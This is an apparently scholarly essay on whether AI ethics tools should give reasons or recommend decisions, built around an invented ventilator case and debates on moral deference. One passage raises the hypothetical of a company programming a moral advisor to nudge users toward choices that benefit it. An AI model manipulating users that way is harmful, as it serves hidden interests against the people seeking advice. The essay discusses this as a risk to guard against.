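# Should AI ethics tools give reasons or recommend decisions?

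## What ethics tools produce and who decides

An ethics tool is an AI system that helps a person decide what is morally right. Researchers have built a few, several of them for hospitals, and people increasingly ask general chatbots moral questions. Both kinds of tool can either lay out the considerations and let the user decide, or tell the user what to do. Which they should do depends partly on the philosophical question of what people lose by accepting a moral verdict they didn't reach themselves, and partly on the empirical question of what people do with advice.

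### One case and six possible outputs

In an invented but ordinary hospital case, a woman of 76 arrives with severe pneumonia. She is delirious and lacks capacity, meaning she cannot understand and weigh the decision about her treatment. Four years ago she signed an advance directive, a document stating which treatments she would refuse if she could no longer speak for herself. In it she refused mechanical ventilation. Her doctor expects antibiotics to clear the infection, but she would need a ventilator for about a week while they work, and she will probably die without it. Her daughter asks the doctor to treat her. The daughter says that her mother wrote the directive after watching a brother spend his last months on a machine, and that she never had a curable infection in mind.

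Physicians' ethical difficulties often involve impaired capacity, disagreement with the family or decisions at the end of life, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review of the arguments for and against. The pneumonia case involves all three. An ethics tool could return any of the following.

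| Output | What the doctor would see | What remains for him to do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and past cases | The directive's wording and date, the odds of recovery, and two earlier cases: in one the doctors honoured a refusal, in the other they set it aside | Judge which facts matter and which case is closer, then choose |
| Considerations for and against | For ventilating: recovery is likely, and she may not have had a curable illness in view. Against: she refused this very treatment while competent, and the document makes no exceptions | Weigh the considerations and choose |
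| Ranked list | 1. Ventilate for seven days, then review. 2. Treat without a ventilator. 3. Ventilate with no time limit | Accept or revise the order |
| Recommendation with reasons | "Ventilate for seven days, then review", with an argument that the directive concerns permanent dependence on a machine | Check the argument, then accept or reject it |
| Bare recommendation | "Ventilate for seven days, then review" | Accept or reject it |
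| Automatic decision | A notice that the hospital's software has ordered the ventilator | Nothing, unless he steps in to stop it |

From here on, a recommendation means an output that names one option as the one to take, with or without reasons. A reasons-only output gives considerations for and against the options without naming one to take. The ranked list is harder to classify. It contains no instruction to the doctor, but if the options are ordered by moral merit, it effectively recommends the top one.

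Choosing what the tool lists also takes judgement, well before it produces anything like a verdict. If it lists the directive's wording but omits the story about the brother, the case for ventilating nearly disappears, and the doctor may never learn that such a case existed.

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) sets out a formal scheme for moral assistants that shows where the line between reasons and recommendation falls in practice. The user describes the quandary, q. A function R gives the set of possible responses, R(q) = A, which here might contain ventilating for a limited time, treating without a ventilator, and giving comfort care only. A second function, F, gives the probable consequences of each action a in A, F(a) = C. The model then turns each abstract value v, such as loyalty or fairness, into a precept for this situation, ψ(q, v) = p. Respect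 for autonomy, for example, might become "follow her refusal if she meant it to cover an illness like this one". The function ψ is partial, so some values yield no precept for some situations. Finally, the model checks the consequences of each action against the precepts.

Up to this point, a program has produced only reasons. It could print the comparison and stop, or it could use the same analysis to pick the action that best fits the precepts. A program that gives only reasons is therefore not necessarily less capable than one that recommends a decision, since its builders may have chosen not to display the last step.

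### The design of the output and the use made of it

The table describes what the tool displays, which is separate from how the doctor uses it. In evaluative use, the doctor weighs the advice as one input and reaches their own verdict, while in decisive use, the doctor accepts the advice as the verdict instead of weighing the matter themselves.

A doctor can treat a tool's output as a decision even when the tool gives only reasons. Suppose it lists five considerations in favour of ventilating and two against, and a tired doctor counts them and orders the ventilator. The tool did not recommend this, but the doctor relied on the count instead of weighing the considerations. A single piece of information can have the same effect. Benzinger and colleagues list a proposed Patient Preference Predictor, which would use an incapacitated patient's characteristics and data on other people's treatment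 preferences to estimate what she would have wanted. The prediction would contain no moral verdict, but a doctor who believes that the patient's wishes should govern, and who takes the prediction at face value, would have nothing left to decide.

The reverse also happens. Suppose the tool recommends seven days on the ventilator because the directive concerns permanent dependence. The doctor notices that the recommendation depends on that reading, so he calls the family physician who discussed the document with the patient. He learns that she had asked specifically about pneumonia and still wanted to refuse ventilation, and he decides against it. He received a recommendation but used it evaluatively, and that would have been true even if the family physician had confirmed the daughter's account and he had followed the tool's advice.

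It is hard to tell from outside whether someone weighed a tool's recommendation or simply accepted it. A record showing that doctors followed the tool nine times in ten doesn't settle the question. Better evidence comes from cases in which the advice is mistaken, or from asking people to defend their choice without mentioning the tool. But people can fail the first test despite careful thought if a bad argument persuades them, and they can pass the second by making up a good defence afterwards.

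Letting advice settle an ethical question isn't always careless. A junior doctor might reasonably conclude that an experienced ethics committee will judge better than he can at three in the morning, and follow its advice for that reason. This is closely related to what philosophers call moral deference, adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, uses "evaluative AI" for decision support that presents evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. The term can be confusing because it describes a tool's design, and a person can still use such a tool decisively. Miller also gives a good reason to distinguish design from use. The builders of early decision-support systems assumed that people would consider a recommendation and follow it when appropriate, but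 later research found that people often ignored recommendations they did not trust and at other times blindly followed wrong ones.

Philosophers tend to sort proposals for moral assistants by the role the machine plays. Galatolo and colleagues describe a spectrum from "exhaustive" enhancement, in which the AI makes moral judgements for people, to "auxiliary" enhancement, in which it helps them make their own. The spectrum is useful, but it does not specify whether the AI gives reasons or recommendations. A well-known proposal by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu counts as auxiliary because users supply their own moral principles, but the assistant then tells them which action fits those principles best. A doctor who entered "a patient's earlier wishes come first" would get back something like "do not ventilate", which is a recommendation. Galatolo and colleagues object that this design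 still excludes the user from the deliberation. The objection has force if users simply act on the answer, but nothing in the design prevents them from arguing with it.

### Programs that compared cases and a program that gave verdicts

Researchers were choosing between these designs decades before language models. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) described a program that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. McLaren and Ashley drew on casuistry, the practice of reasoning from particular cases, which medical ethicists had recently revived. The ethicist Carson Strong had proposed a casuistic procedure that begins by identifying the principles and duties at stake, listing the options, and working out how cases of this type can differ. The next step is to find, for each option, a paradigm case in which it would be justified, and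 the last is to ask which paradigm the present case most resembles. For the woman with pneumonia, one paradigm might be a dying patient whose directive describes exactly that situation, and the other might be a patient who refused ventilation for fear of permanent dependence and now needs it for a week. Truth-Teller made the kind of comparison the last step requires and left the other steps to people.

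The program took a structured description of each case as input, not prose. The description listed who might tell the truth, who would hear it, who else the decision would affect, how these people were related to one another (the program had a taxonomy of about 80 relationships), what actions were possible, and what reasons supported each action. The program then worked in four phases.

1. **Alignment** matched similar reasons across the two cases and marked those that appeared in only one. Reasons could match at an abstract level, because each of them fell under fairness, veracity, producing benefit or avoiding harm.
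2. **Qualification** tagged each reason with features that raised or lowered its importance, such as whether it was altruistic, whether an ethical principle backed it, and how much trust and duty the relationship involved.
3. **Marshaling** selected the similarities and differences worth presenting, given how comparable the two cases were.
4. **Interpretation** turned the selection into English.

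One reason counted as stronger than another if its consequences were more critical, or if it rated higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and lower on none. If two reasons had equally critical consequences and each rated higher on a different feature, neither counted as stronger.

In the example that McLaren and Ashley trace through the program, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, a youth baseball coach, must decide whether to disclose that his star player is three months over the age limit. The program's text gives each man a reason of fairness to speak and a reason of benefit to keep quiet. It then gives reasons why each might have the stronger case for speaking. Fairness weighs more for Victor, because a client places more trust in a lawyer than opposing players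 place in a coach. But Terry would be setting an example of honesty for children, he would lose little by speaking, and his motives are unselfish, whereas Victor might speak partly to win goodwill. The text does not tell either man what to do. When Terry's case was replaced with that of Josh, whom a murderer asks for the address of his next intended victim, the program classed the dilemmas as hard to compare, because a life was at stake in only one of them.

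Five ethicists graded twenty of the program's comparisons and two written by people on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which were which. The program's comparisons averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context, while the human ones averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8. Two of the program's texts scored higher than one of the human texts on every measure. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that the gap is a rough indication at best, because there were only two human texts, on different pairs of cases. Strong himself was also among the graders. The study did not test whether reading the comparisons helped anyone make better decisions.

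One grader questioned Truth-Teller's treatment of "enhance professional status" and "realize a financial gain" as instances of the same general reason, producing benefit. Truth-Teller did not recommend what to do, but its builders had to decide in advance which reasons count as alike, and an ethicist could reasonably disagree with them.

McLaren's next system, SIROCCO, retrieved material relevant to a given case. McLaren (2003) explains in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* that abstract principles are hard to connect to concrete facts, because nobody can write down conditions that settle, for every future case, whether a principle such as "respect a patient's refusal" applies. But when experts explain their decisions in particular cases, they link principles to specific facts, and a large enough collection of these links works as a definition by example. SIROCCO used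 such links from a large set of professional ethics cases to predict which principles and precedents might be relevant to a new one. It did better than a version of itself without the links and a program that searched the full text of the cases. A SIROCCO for hospitals would fit the first row of the table. It might find earlier disputes over directives, along with the principles that experts applied to them, and leave the doctor to reason from there.

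*MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), by contrast, presented a prototype adviser for health care workers that was meant to determine the correct course of action. The adviser built on *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who organise medical ethics around autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. These principles give rise to prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. The hard cases are those in which duties conflict, because the principles include no rule for deciding which should prevail. The program used machine learning to extract a decision principle from cases of one type of dilemma, then applied it to similar and new cases. For the pneumonia patient, a system of this sort would take in how far each option respects or violates each duty and return an answer. That answer could only be as good as the judgements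 in the cases the program learned from, and a doctor who saw only the answer could not examine those judgements.

Benzinger and colleagues report that MedEthEx never got past the testing stage. Of the five later applications in their table, four were still proposals. The fifth, METHAD, had reached a proof of concept and returns a number from zero (against) to one (in favour).

The two designs have different aims. McLaren begins *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), a survey of the field, by asking how machines can "support, or even more significantly replace" humans in ethical reasoning. McLaren then lists the obstacles: principles are hard to apply through formal deduction, philosophers have not agreed on a theory, and people's moral premises are varied, poorly understood and often bound up with religion. These obstacles make a computed verdict hard to justify. Comparing cases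 avoids some of this difficulty, since a comparison can be useful to people who hold different theories. Some difficulty remains because people still dispute what counts as the same reason.

### General chatbots

The builders of Truth-Teller and MedEthEx fixed the form of the output, but a chatbot's user largely determines it. If the doctor types "What should I take into account?", he will probably get considerations for and against. If he types "Should I ventilate her?", he may get a recommendation with reasons. Following up the first question with "So what would you do?" can also get him a recommendation. The user also describes the case, so the daughter and the doctor could ask the same system about the same dilemma and receive different lists of considerations.

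The makers' intentions also don't matter much. The IEAI, an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, observes that people increasingly use automated systems to support or outsource ethical decisions, and that some of these systems were never designed to give ethical advice. Galatolo and colleagues add that people tend to credit language models with moral expertise, which makes people more likely to ask them for such advice.

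A chatbot can also supply a reasoning trail and a confidence score with its answer. A reasoning trail is the series of steps, displayed or stored, that the tool presents as its route to an output. A confidence score is a number or phrase giving the tool's level of certainty in that output. Both seem useful for accountability, which is the obligation to explain and justify a decision to others and to bear the consequences. The doctor owes such an explanation to the daughter tonight, and perhaps to an ethics committee next month. He could file the reasoning trail in the patient's notes with the line "confidence: 85%". Whether that would help him answer the daughter depends on whether the steps reflect how the tool reached its output, what the 85 per cent refers to, and whether he has thought about the directive himself.

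## Philosophical arguments about moral judgement

Suppose the doctor accepts the tool's recommendation without thinking the case through, orders seven days on the ventilator, and happens to do the right thing. Pessimists about moral deference think something has still gone wrong. Optimists think that relying on another person's moral judgement can be as sensible as relying on their medical judgement. Most of these philosophers were writing about human advisers, such as a friend, a rabbi or a professor, but pessimism provides the main argument for tools that give only reasons, and optimism provides the main argument for tools that recommend decisions.

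### What a person misses by deferring

Hills (2013) begins *Moral Testimony* with a puzzle: you can take a knowledgeable friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but taking her word on whether it is wrong to eat them seems odd, even if she knows the answer and you would come to know it by trusting her. Hills calls a moral claim made without supporting reasons "pure moral testimony". A recommendation without reasons from an ethics tool is a claim of this kind.

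Hills explains the oddity through moral understanding, which is understanding why a moral claim is true. Let *p* be the claim that the doctor should ventilate the woman with pneumonia, and let *q* be the reason, that she feared permanent dependence on a machine and will need this one for a week. To understand why *p*, the doctor must believe that *p* is true and that *q* is the reason for it. He must also be able to do six things:

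1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain it in his own words;
3. conclude that *p*, or probably *p*, from *q*;
4. reach the right conclusion *p′* in a similar case from a similar reason *q′*;
5. give *q* as the explanation when he knows only that *p*;
6. give *q′* as the explanation when he knows only that *p′*.

The fourth ability matters most in practice. Suppose a patient the following month refused dialysis after watching an aunt depend on it for years, but now needs it for only a few days. A doctor who understood the first case would see that similar reasoning might apply, while one who had only read "ventilate" on a screen would have no reasoning to carry over. Hills compares these abilities to know-how, which people acquire through practice and usually can't learn by being told.

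Hills's argument has two premises. The first is that moral understanding matters, partly because it helps people judge new cases and partly because fully good action means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant's example was two shopkeepers who give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good, but the reasons that make the action right played no part in his choice, so in her view his action is right but lacks moral worth. The second premise is that people who rely on pure testimony get the conclusion without the understanding. She concludes that adults have a strong reason to work out moral questions for themselves.

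Applying this to the design of ethics tools requires assuming that people who see a recommendation will tend to defer, while people who see only considerations will practise their own judgement. Philosophy can't establish that claim, because it is about behaviour. Hills's argument also counts mainly against recommendations given without reasons. She doesn't object to advice that the recipient critically assesses, so she would not criticise a doctor who gets a recommendation with reasons and checks those reasons.

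Optimists reply that testimony can convey reasons too. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, points out that one person can tell another that an action is wrong because it is cruel, and that people acquire much of their scientific understanding from textbooks and lectures. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* similarly distinguishes testimony that the hearer simply defers to from cooperative testimony, which can be a source of understanding. A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), grants that testimony alone yields at best knowledge, but denies that anyone would understand more by ignoring a reliable source. This last reply seems right to me as far as it goes, because a doctor who has read a reliable recommendation can still ask why it is correct.

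Hills concedes that some people do better to find a good adviser and do as the adviser tells them. She compares them to someone who can't stop at one glass of wine and so does better not to start, although a virtuous person might drink one and stop. She concludes that deferring is usually less than ideal, though not always unacceptable. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2014) thinks that virtue requires a person's moral beliefs, feelings and motives to fit together, and that a belief taken on trust may stay isolated from the rest. But he allows that deferring might almost always be the best option when finding out for oneself is difficult, because not deferring carries a greater risk of acting wrongly.

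Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, argues that forming a moral belief on someone's word is less troubling than keeping it on that basis, a compromise that suits the hospital well. A student who accepts a professor's conclusion in class and later works through the reasoning has done nothing regrettable. If he still believes it years later only because the professor said so, he has failed to make the belief his own. Knutzen adds that deferring makes sense when the matter is urgent, since a person with more time can suspend belief and think further. He also notes that reflection can take time better spent on other moral goals. By this standard, the doctor may follow the tool at three in the morning, provided he thinks about the directive afterwards. Knutzen's objection applies in full if the doctor consults the tool in every such case for ten years and never thinks about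 its directives.

### Practice and the Socratic assistant

That doctor might undergo what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Moral judgement is a skill that needs practice, so people may become worse at it if machines take over the occasions for practice. Unlike Hills's worry, this one concerns the long run. Even if each act of deference were harmless, a hospital whose staff had stopped working through hard cases would eventually have nobody able to notice when the tool was wrong.

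Moral advice can improve a person's own judgement, depending on how it is given. Sliwa compares learning to recognise unfairness with learning to read X-rays, where a trainee improves by asking an experienced supervisor about the unclear ones. In another example, Anna can't always tell whether an email sounds rude, so she asks a friend who is better at judging tone, and may get better at it herself as a result. A tool could train people in the same way, but it would probably have to let them form a view first and then explain where its answer differs, so a recommendation alone wouldn't be enough.

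Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant to train users in moral deliberation. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes it as an interlocutor that would prompt users to think more carefully and thoroughly. It would supply considerations and leave the decision to them. The argument for it is that moral improvement involves more than reaching correct answers, and that people get better at deliberating only by doing it.

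Galatolo and colleagues endorse the aim of the Socratic assistant but object that Lara and Deckers never specify what kind of reasoning it should produce. A program can be Socratic and still ask useless questions. Galatolo and colleagues also agree with the philosophers Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels that an assistant must be able to justify its verdicts, because people improve through exposure to sound moral reasoning. That leaves room for a Socratic assistant that eventually states a view, just as a good teacher often waits until the student has tried before giving and defending an answer.

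### Why taking advice can be the responsible choice

Sliwa's defence of moral testimony starts from ordinary cases. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his wealthier parents to contribute more than hers. They have an interest in answering yes, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. Susan suspects that her friends are bullying a new girl, but she knows that she makes excuses for them, so she asks for advice too. Neither request seems improper. People ask for moral advice because they suspect their own bias or because someone else is better at drawing a particular moral distinction. A doctor asks a colleague about an X-ray for the same reasons.

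Pessimists favour stranger examples, such as Sam, who sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask what to do. Sliwa agrees that something is badly wrong with Sam, but she thinks the fault is his ignorance of an obvious moral truth and that, given this ignorance, phoning is the best thing he can do. In other cases, she thinks the problem is that the question is controversial, so one friend's opinion is poor evidence, or that the person asking wants someone to blame. She concludes that these cases don't show a general problem with moral testimony. Lewis (2019), in *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism*, replies that the advice cases face a trilemma, depending on how optimists fill in the details.

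In response to the claim about moral worth, Sliwa also argues that someone who seeks reliable advice because she wants to do right is already acting well, and that she would deserve blame for refusing it to protect the moral worth of her own action. If a poor swimmer calls a friend to rescue a drowning child, it doesn't matter whether she earns full moral credit.

In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) argues that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable, and even obligatory, if it would lower a person's risk of doing wrong. The main premise is that people must minimise that risk, at least when other things are equal.

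Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a doctor faces 1,000 decisions, each with one right and one wrong option. Alone, he chooses correctly 70 per cent of the time, while his adviser does so 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 595 | 105 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 255 | 45 |

On his own, the doctor gets 300 decisions wrong. If he always defers to the adviser, he gets 150 wrong, so he wrongs 150 fewer patients. The doctor and the adviser disagree in 360 cases, and the adviser is right in 255 of those, or 71 per cent. These last figures assume that their errors are unrelated, but always deferring prevents 150 more errors than it causes however their mistakes overlap.

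For evaluative use to do better than always deferring, the doctor must be right in more than half of the cases in which he overrules the adviser. In the table, he is right in only 29 per cent of all disagreements, so he needs some sign that the adviser is mistaken in the case at hand. Information the adviser lacks, such as what the patient told her family physician, could be such a sign. A strong feeling that he is right probably isn't, since he presumably had that feeling in many of the 255 cases.

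Enoch's claim also applies only when other things are equal, and errors can differ in seriousness. If the adviser's errors were on average more than twice as serious as the doctor's, its 150 errors would do more harm than his 300. Even an adviser that rarely erred might be a bad one to follow if its errors were to recommend forcing treatment on people who had refused it.

Enoch takes seriously the sense that moral deference is fishy, and traces it to the emotions that go with moral judgement. These emotions respond to the particular things that make an act good or bad, not to goodness or badness in the abstract. For example, a compassionate doctor responds to this woman's fear of living on a machine, while a doctor who defers may care only about doing whatever turns out to be right. Enoch adds that people feel a similar unease about any opaque evidence on moral matters, which would include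 an unexplained output from a computer.

### Where the 85 per cent could come from

The calculation assumed that someone knows how reliable the adviser is. A hospital can compare a diagnostic program's readings with biopsies, but it has no equivalent check for moral verdicts. Sarah McGrath argues, in passages that Sliwa quotes, that to rank people by the accuracy of their moral judgement, you would have to check how often they answer controversial questions correctly, and you could only do that by relying on your own moral reasoning. So even if moral experts exist, they are hard to identify.

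Developers could use expert opinion as a substitute answer key. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (Byrnes and Robinson, 2025) describes proposals to train a program on cases that a consensus of clinical ethicists has labelled permissible or problematic, then test it on new ones. A score of 85 per cent would mean that the program agreed with the ethicists in 85 cases out of 100. How often it was right would depend on how often they were right. If the consensus were right in 80 cases, and all 15 of the program's disagreements fell among those, the program would be right in only 65, fewer than the doctor's 70. If all 15 fell among the ethicists' mistakes, it would be right in 95. The test score is compatible with both results, and nobody knows how often the consensus is right.

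Sliwa replies to McGrath that the missing check affects everyone equally. The doctor can't verify his own 70 per cent, so the problem gives him no reason to prefer his own judgement. She also notes that people trust one another about what they saw, although they can only check each other's eyesight with their own. A person needs some reason to think an adviser is reliable on the question. The adviser may have judged well before, thought about the issue, or been recommended by someone trustworthy.

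This reply works well for human advisers but less well for ethics tools. A doctor could try a tool on cases he feels sure about, but success there would be weak evidence that it can handle the hard cases for which he wants help. Knowing that he is exhausted or biased gives him a reason to lower his estimate of his own reliability, but not to raise his estimate of the tool's. Sliwa's account also excludes testimony on controversial questions. She compares such questions to a dispute over a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake, which the owner can't settle by picking one expert to believe. Many dilemmas that people would bring to an ethics tool are controversial in this way. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, favours using AI as a less partial observer of our conduct, but concedes that even if we could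 question and explain its outputs, we might be unable to tell whether its judgement or ours was better justified.

Enoch's principle still holds, but it can't support a precise figure. It supports deferring to an adviser when there are independent grounds for thinking the adviser is better placed to judge. Those grounds will usually be rough, except when the advice is about facts. For example, researchers could test a program that predicts patients' wishes on people who can still state them. A score of 85 per cent would then have a clear meaning, though it wouldn't show that the doctor ought to follow those wishes.

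### An adviser that applies the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor partly avoids the need for an agreed set of correct moral answers, because it aims to work out what the user's own principles imply. The argument for it is roughly that people disagree about morality, so a tool with one built-in moral theory would impose that theory on everyone. But people also fail by their own standards, because they are tired, biased or short of information. A tool with more information could identify which action their values favour, and following its advice would be a way of living by those values. An earlier version, proposed by Savulescu and Hannah Maslen and summarised by Erler and Müller, would also monitor the user's body, mental state and surroundings to warn of bias or fatigue.

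When a tool bases its recommendation on a user's stated principles, the user can partly check it by asking whether it follows from them. But principles rarely settle hard cases. A doctor who tells the tool that a patient's earlier wishes come first still needs to know whether those wishes covered a curable pneumonia. If the tool decides this for him, it makes the moral judgement he was supposed to supply. A hospital would also have to decide whose values to enter. If the tool uses the doctor's, a patient's treatment could depend on who is on duty.

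Galatolo and colleagues also object that an assistant that only applies people's existing principles may become an echo chamber and can't help anyone whose principles are bad. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that there must be limits on what users may enter. Such limits would clearly exclude a principle of maximising suffering. Galatolo and colleagues reply that setting limits itself means taking a moral stance. That is true, but excluding cruelty is a much smaller commitment than choosing a whole moral theory. The limits would prevent the worst uses but leave most of the echo-chamber problem unsolved.

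### Advice that replaces reasons and advice that joins them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's influential account of authority explains why decisive use can be rational. When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, the arbitrator considers the reasons on both sides and rules. If each of them then weighed those reasons again to decide whether to comply, going to the arbitrator would have been pointless. On Raz's account, the ruling replaces the reasons the arbitrator was supposed to consider, and adding it to them would count them twice. If the tool's recommendation already reflected the odds of recovery, the doctor would count those odds twice by treating them and the recommendation as separate reasons to ventilate.

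Raz thought an authority was legitimate when people would comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following it than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The comparison between 70 and 85 per cent is a numerical version of this test. But Raz added that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Optimists and pessimists can therefore both accept his account and disagree about whether moral questions are among those matters.

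Jennifer Lackey objects to treating experts as authorities in this sense because, if an expert's word replaced all your own reasons, you would have none left for recognising an outrageous claim. She prefers to think of the expert as an adviser whose testimony you weigh with your other evidence. An example from Sliwa supports her, although it comes from a defence of testimony. If a trusted doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, the patient should consider what else she knows about cyanide.

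Hills distinguishes testimony, which the hearer simply believes, from advice, which the hearer scrutinises. This resembles the distinction between decisive and evaluative use. Sliwa doubts that Hills's distinction is sharp, because believing a doctor usually involves some checking and taking a friend's advice sometimes involves very little. She also thinks that further reflection can be a mistake, because someone who asked for advice out of fear of her own bias may rationalise it away.

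A workable position between Raz and Lackey is to defer to the adviser on the reasons it has considered, while watching for information it lacked and for signs of gross error. The doctor wouldn't recalculate the odds of recovery, but he would still call the family physician, and he would stop if the tool recommended something monstrous. To do this, he has to know what the tool took into account, so even a recommendation that people mean to follow should list the considerations behind it.

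### The debate in clinical ethics

Benzinger and colleagues collected the reasons that scholars had published for and against using AI in clinical ethical decisions. In September 2022 they found 44 publications, 20 of them commentaries. Autonomy came up most often, because many of the proposed tools would predict what incapacitated patients want. Supporters argued that relatives often choose treatment the patient would have refused, and that accurate predictions would prevent this and ease the burden on families. They also hoped the tools would reach small hospitals and primary care. Critics replied that people's preferences are too unstable to predict, that statistics about similar patients are a poor basis for respecting an individual, and that relatives might feel worse if the prediction contradicted them. Some expected AI to reduce bias in decisions, but more of the reasons were that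 it could introduce bias, for example if hospitals adjusted the predictions to suit their budgets.

The review also recorded a worry like Vallor's, that clinicians develop ethical sensitivity by working through difficult cases and would develop less of it if a program did this for them. Other scholars expected such tools to promote ethical competence. Benzinger and colleagues did not grade the quality of the arguments, so how often a reason appeared shows only how much it interested scholars. Most strikingly, the publications contained almost nothing about how people and machines would interact, although that is a standard topic for other medical decision aids. They also offered no way to test the competing predictions, because researchers still dispute how to measure the quality of ethics support from humans.

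Byrnes and Robinson have since addressed the interaction directly, using a case from one author's work as a clinical ethicist. A 17-year-old who had tested HIV positive since birth began refusing his antiretroviral drugs during a hospital stay. He understood his situation well. The nurses feared for his health but hated the idea of forcing him. The ethicist explained that staff may sometimes override a refusal to give a life-saving drug, especially when one dose is enough. With this patient, they would have to use force twice a day, indefinitely, and the treatment could work in the long term only with his cooperation. The staff then knew what to do and why this case differed from others in which force would be right.

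Such a program might have reached the same verdict. But Byrnes and Robinson argue that even if it displayed the weights it gave to autonomy and health, it couldn't explain why autonomy weighed more in this case. Telling the family that autonomy had the higher number would be like explaining that a team won because it scored more points. But the nurses could apply the ethicist's explanation to the next refusal, which is what Hills means by understanding.

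Byrnes and Robinson argue that if a chatbot wrote the missing explanation, it would be a rationalisation after the event. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches online for respectable reasons. The comparison shows that an explanation can misdescribe how a recommendation came about, but not that the reasons it gives are bad. If a chatbot had pointed out that forced treatment would never end and couldn't succeed without the boy's cooperation, the nurses could have checked both points themselves and repeated them to the family. These reasons can support the nurses' own decision even if they don't explain how the program reached its recommendation.

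Byrnes and Robinson's other objection is a dilemma about authority. If staff may disregard the program, they will follow it only when they already agree, so consulting it is a waste of time. If they must obey it, nothing prevents harm when it is wrong, and its errors may become entrenched because nobody is in a position to call them errors. Employing ethicists to check every recommendation would remove the savings that made the program attractive.

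The second half of the dilemma is persuasive, but the first half is weaker, because advice that people may ignore is pointless only if they have no idea how good it is. A team with good grounds to trust a program would have a reason to follow it if undecided, and to reconsider if it leaned the other way. In the earlier table, when the doctor and the adviser agree, they are right in 595 of 640 cases (93 per cent), so agreement is informative too. The missing answer key, however, makes it hard to judge how good the advice is. Byrnes and Robinson believe that human ethicists largely escape the dilemma because they give reasons that staff must answer, and because they learn about the case by talking to staff. A chatbot that asks questions and responds to objections could reproduce some of that exchange, though it would still depend on what the staff chose to tell it.

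*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, a paper on machine-learning decision aids in medicine generally, proposes that doctors and patients interpret a program's output together. It draws on Onora O'Neill's interpretation of Kant, in which people who reason together are "fellow workers" who give one another reasons open to challenge. Patients don't need medical expertise to ask why, and their asking puts the doctor under pressure to find a justification other than the program's say-so. The paper suggests this could counter automation bias, the tendency to substitute a machine's recommendation for one's own judgement. It cites research on accountability, which found that people reason in a more balanced way when they know they will have to give reasons but don't know which kind.

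The paper answers three objections to co-reasoning. The first is that it asks too much of busy doctors and sick patients. The paper replies that the practice already exists in part and must fit with other demands, including efficiency. The second is that the proposal is vague, and the paper replies that the details should vary with the setting. The third is that patients would become liable for the outcome. The paper denies this, because taking part in the reasoning is different from answering for the result. The first reply is the least satisfying, because the woman with pneumonia can't reason with anyone, and her daughter, who could take the role, has wishes of her own. Still, the proposal has a practical advantage over Hills's ideal of the independent judge, because the doctor doesn't have to resist the machine's influence alone when somebody else in the room is entitled to an explanation.

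### Whether a list of reasons can be neutral

An AI ethics tool that gives only reasons still depends on its builders' moral choices. Galatolo and colleagues observe that an assistant can help someone deliberate without being sure which action is right, but they also hold that nobody can assess the moral import of an action's consequences without some background moral theory. Their own scheme begins with a set of abstract values, which someone has to choose. Benzinger and colleagues note that the developers of METHAD, a program that scores medical interventions from zero to one, left justice out of it. A tool that used the same values to list considerations would omit fairness to other patients, and a doctor reading the list would see no sign of the omission.

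A tool's wording also influences its users. "She refused this treatment while competent" and "she signed a form four years ago" can describe the same directive, but a reader would probably give the first more weight. The order of the considerations and their level of detail also have an effect, and a tool can present the daughter's testimony as one consideration or divide it into three. The two-column format suggests that moral reasoning consists of adding up each side, an idea that *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* rejects. Following O'Neill, the paper argues that principles usually constrain one another and that people must satisfy several at once, so a doctor can't make up for poor care by obtaining excellent consent.

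Erler and Müller warn that a company might program a moral advisor to nudge users towards actions that benefit the company or its partners. They suggest certification, reviews by users and experts, and a detailed justification for every recommendation. These remedies suit tools that recommend decisions better than tools that list considerations. A reviewer can notice that a tool keeps recommending the expensive option, but may only notice a slanted choice of considerations by comparing many lists with what a good ethicist would have included.

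Defenders of reasons-only output can reply that influence comes in degrees. A reader can dispute a listed consideration, dismiss it as unimportant, or add another, and a bare recommendation allows none of this. Builders can also state which values the tool draws on, and users can ask it for the strongest consideration it left out. This is a fair defence of reasons-only output over a bare recommendation, but it is less effective against a recommendation with reasons, which allows the same responses and also discloses which option the tool favours.

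Withholding a verdict can mislead people in another way. Suppose Sam, standing by the lake, consulted a tool that listed the child's life on one side and the cost of his suit on the other, and left him to weigh them. Both entries would be accurate, but the layout would imply that it was unclear whether he should save the child.

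## Philosophical arguments about responsibility

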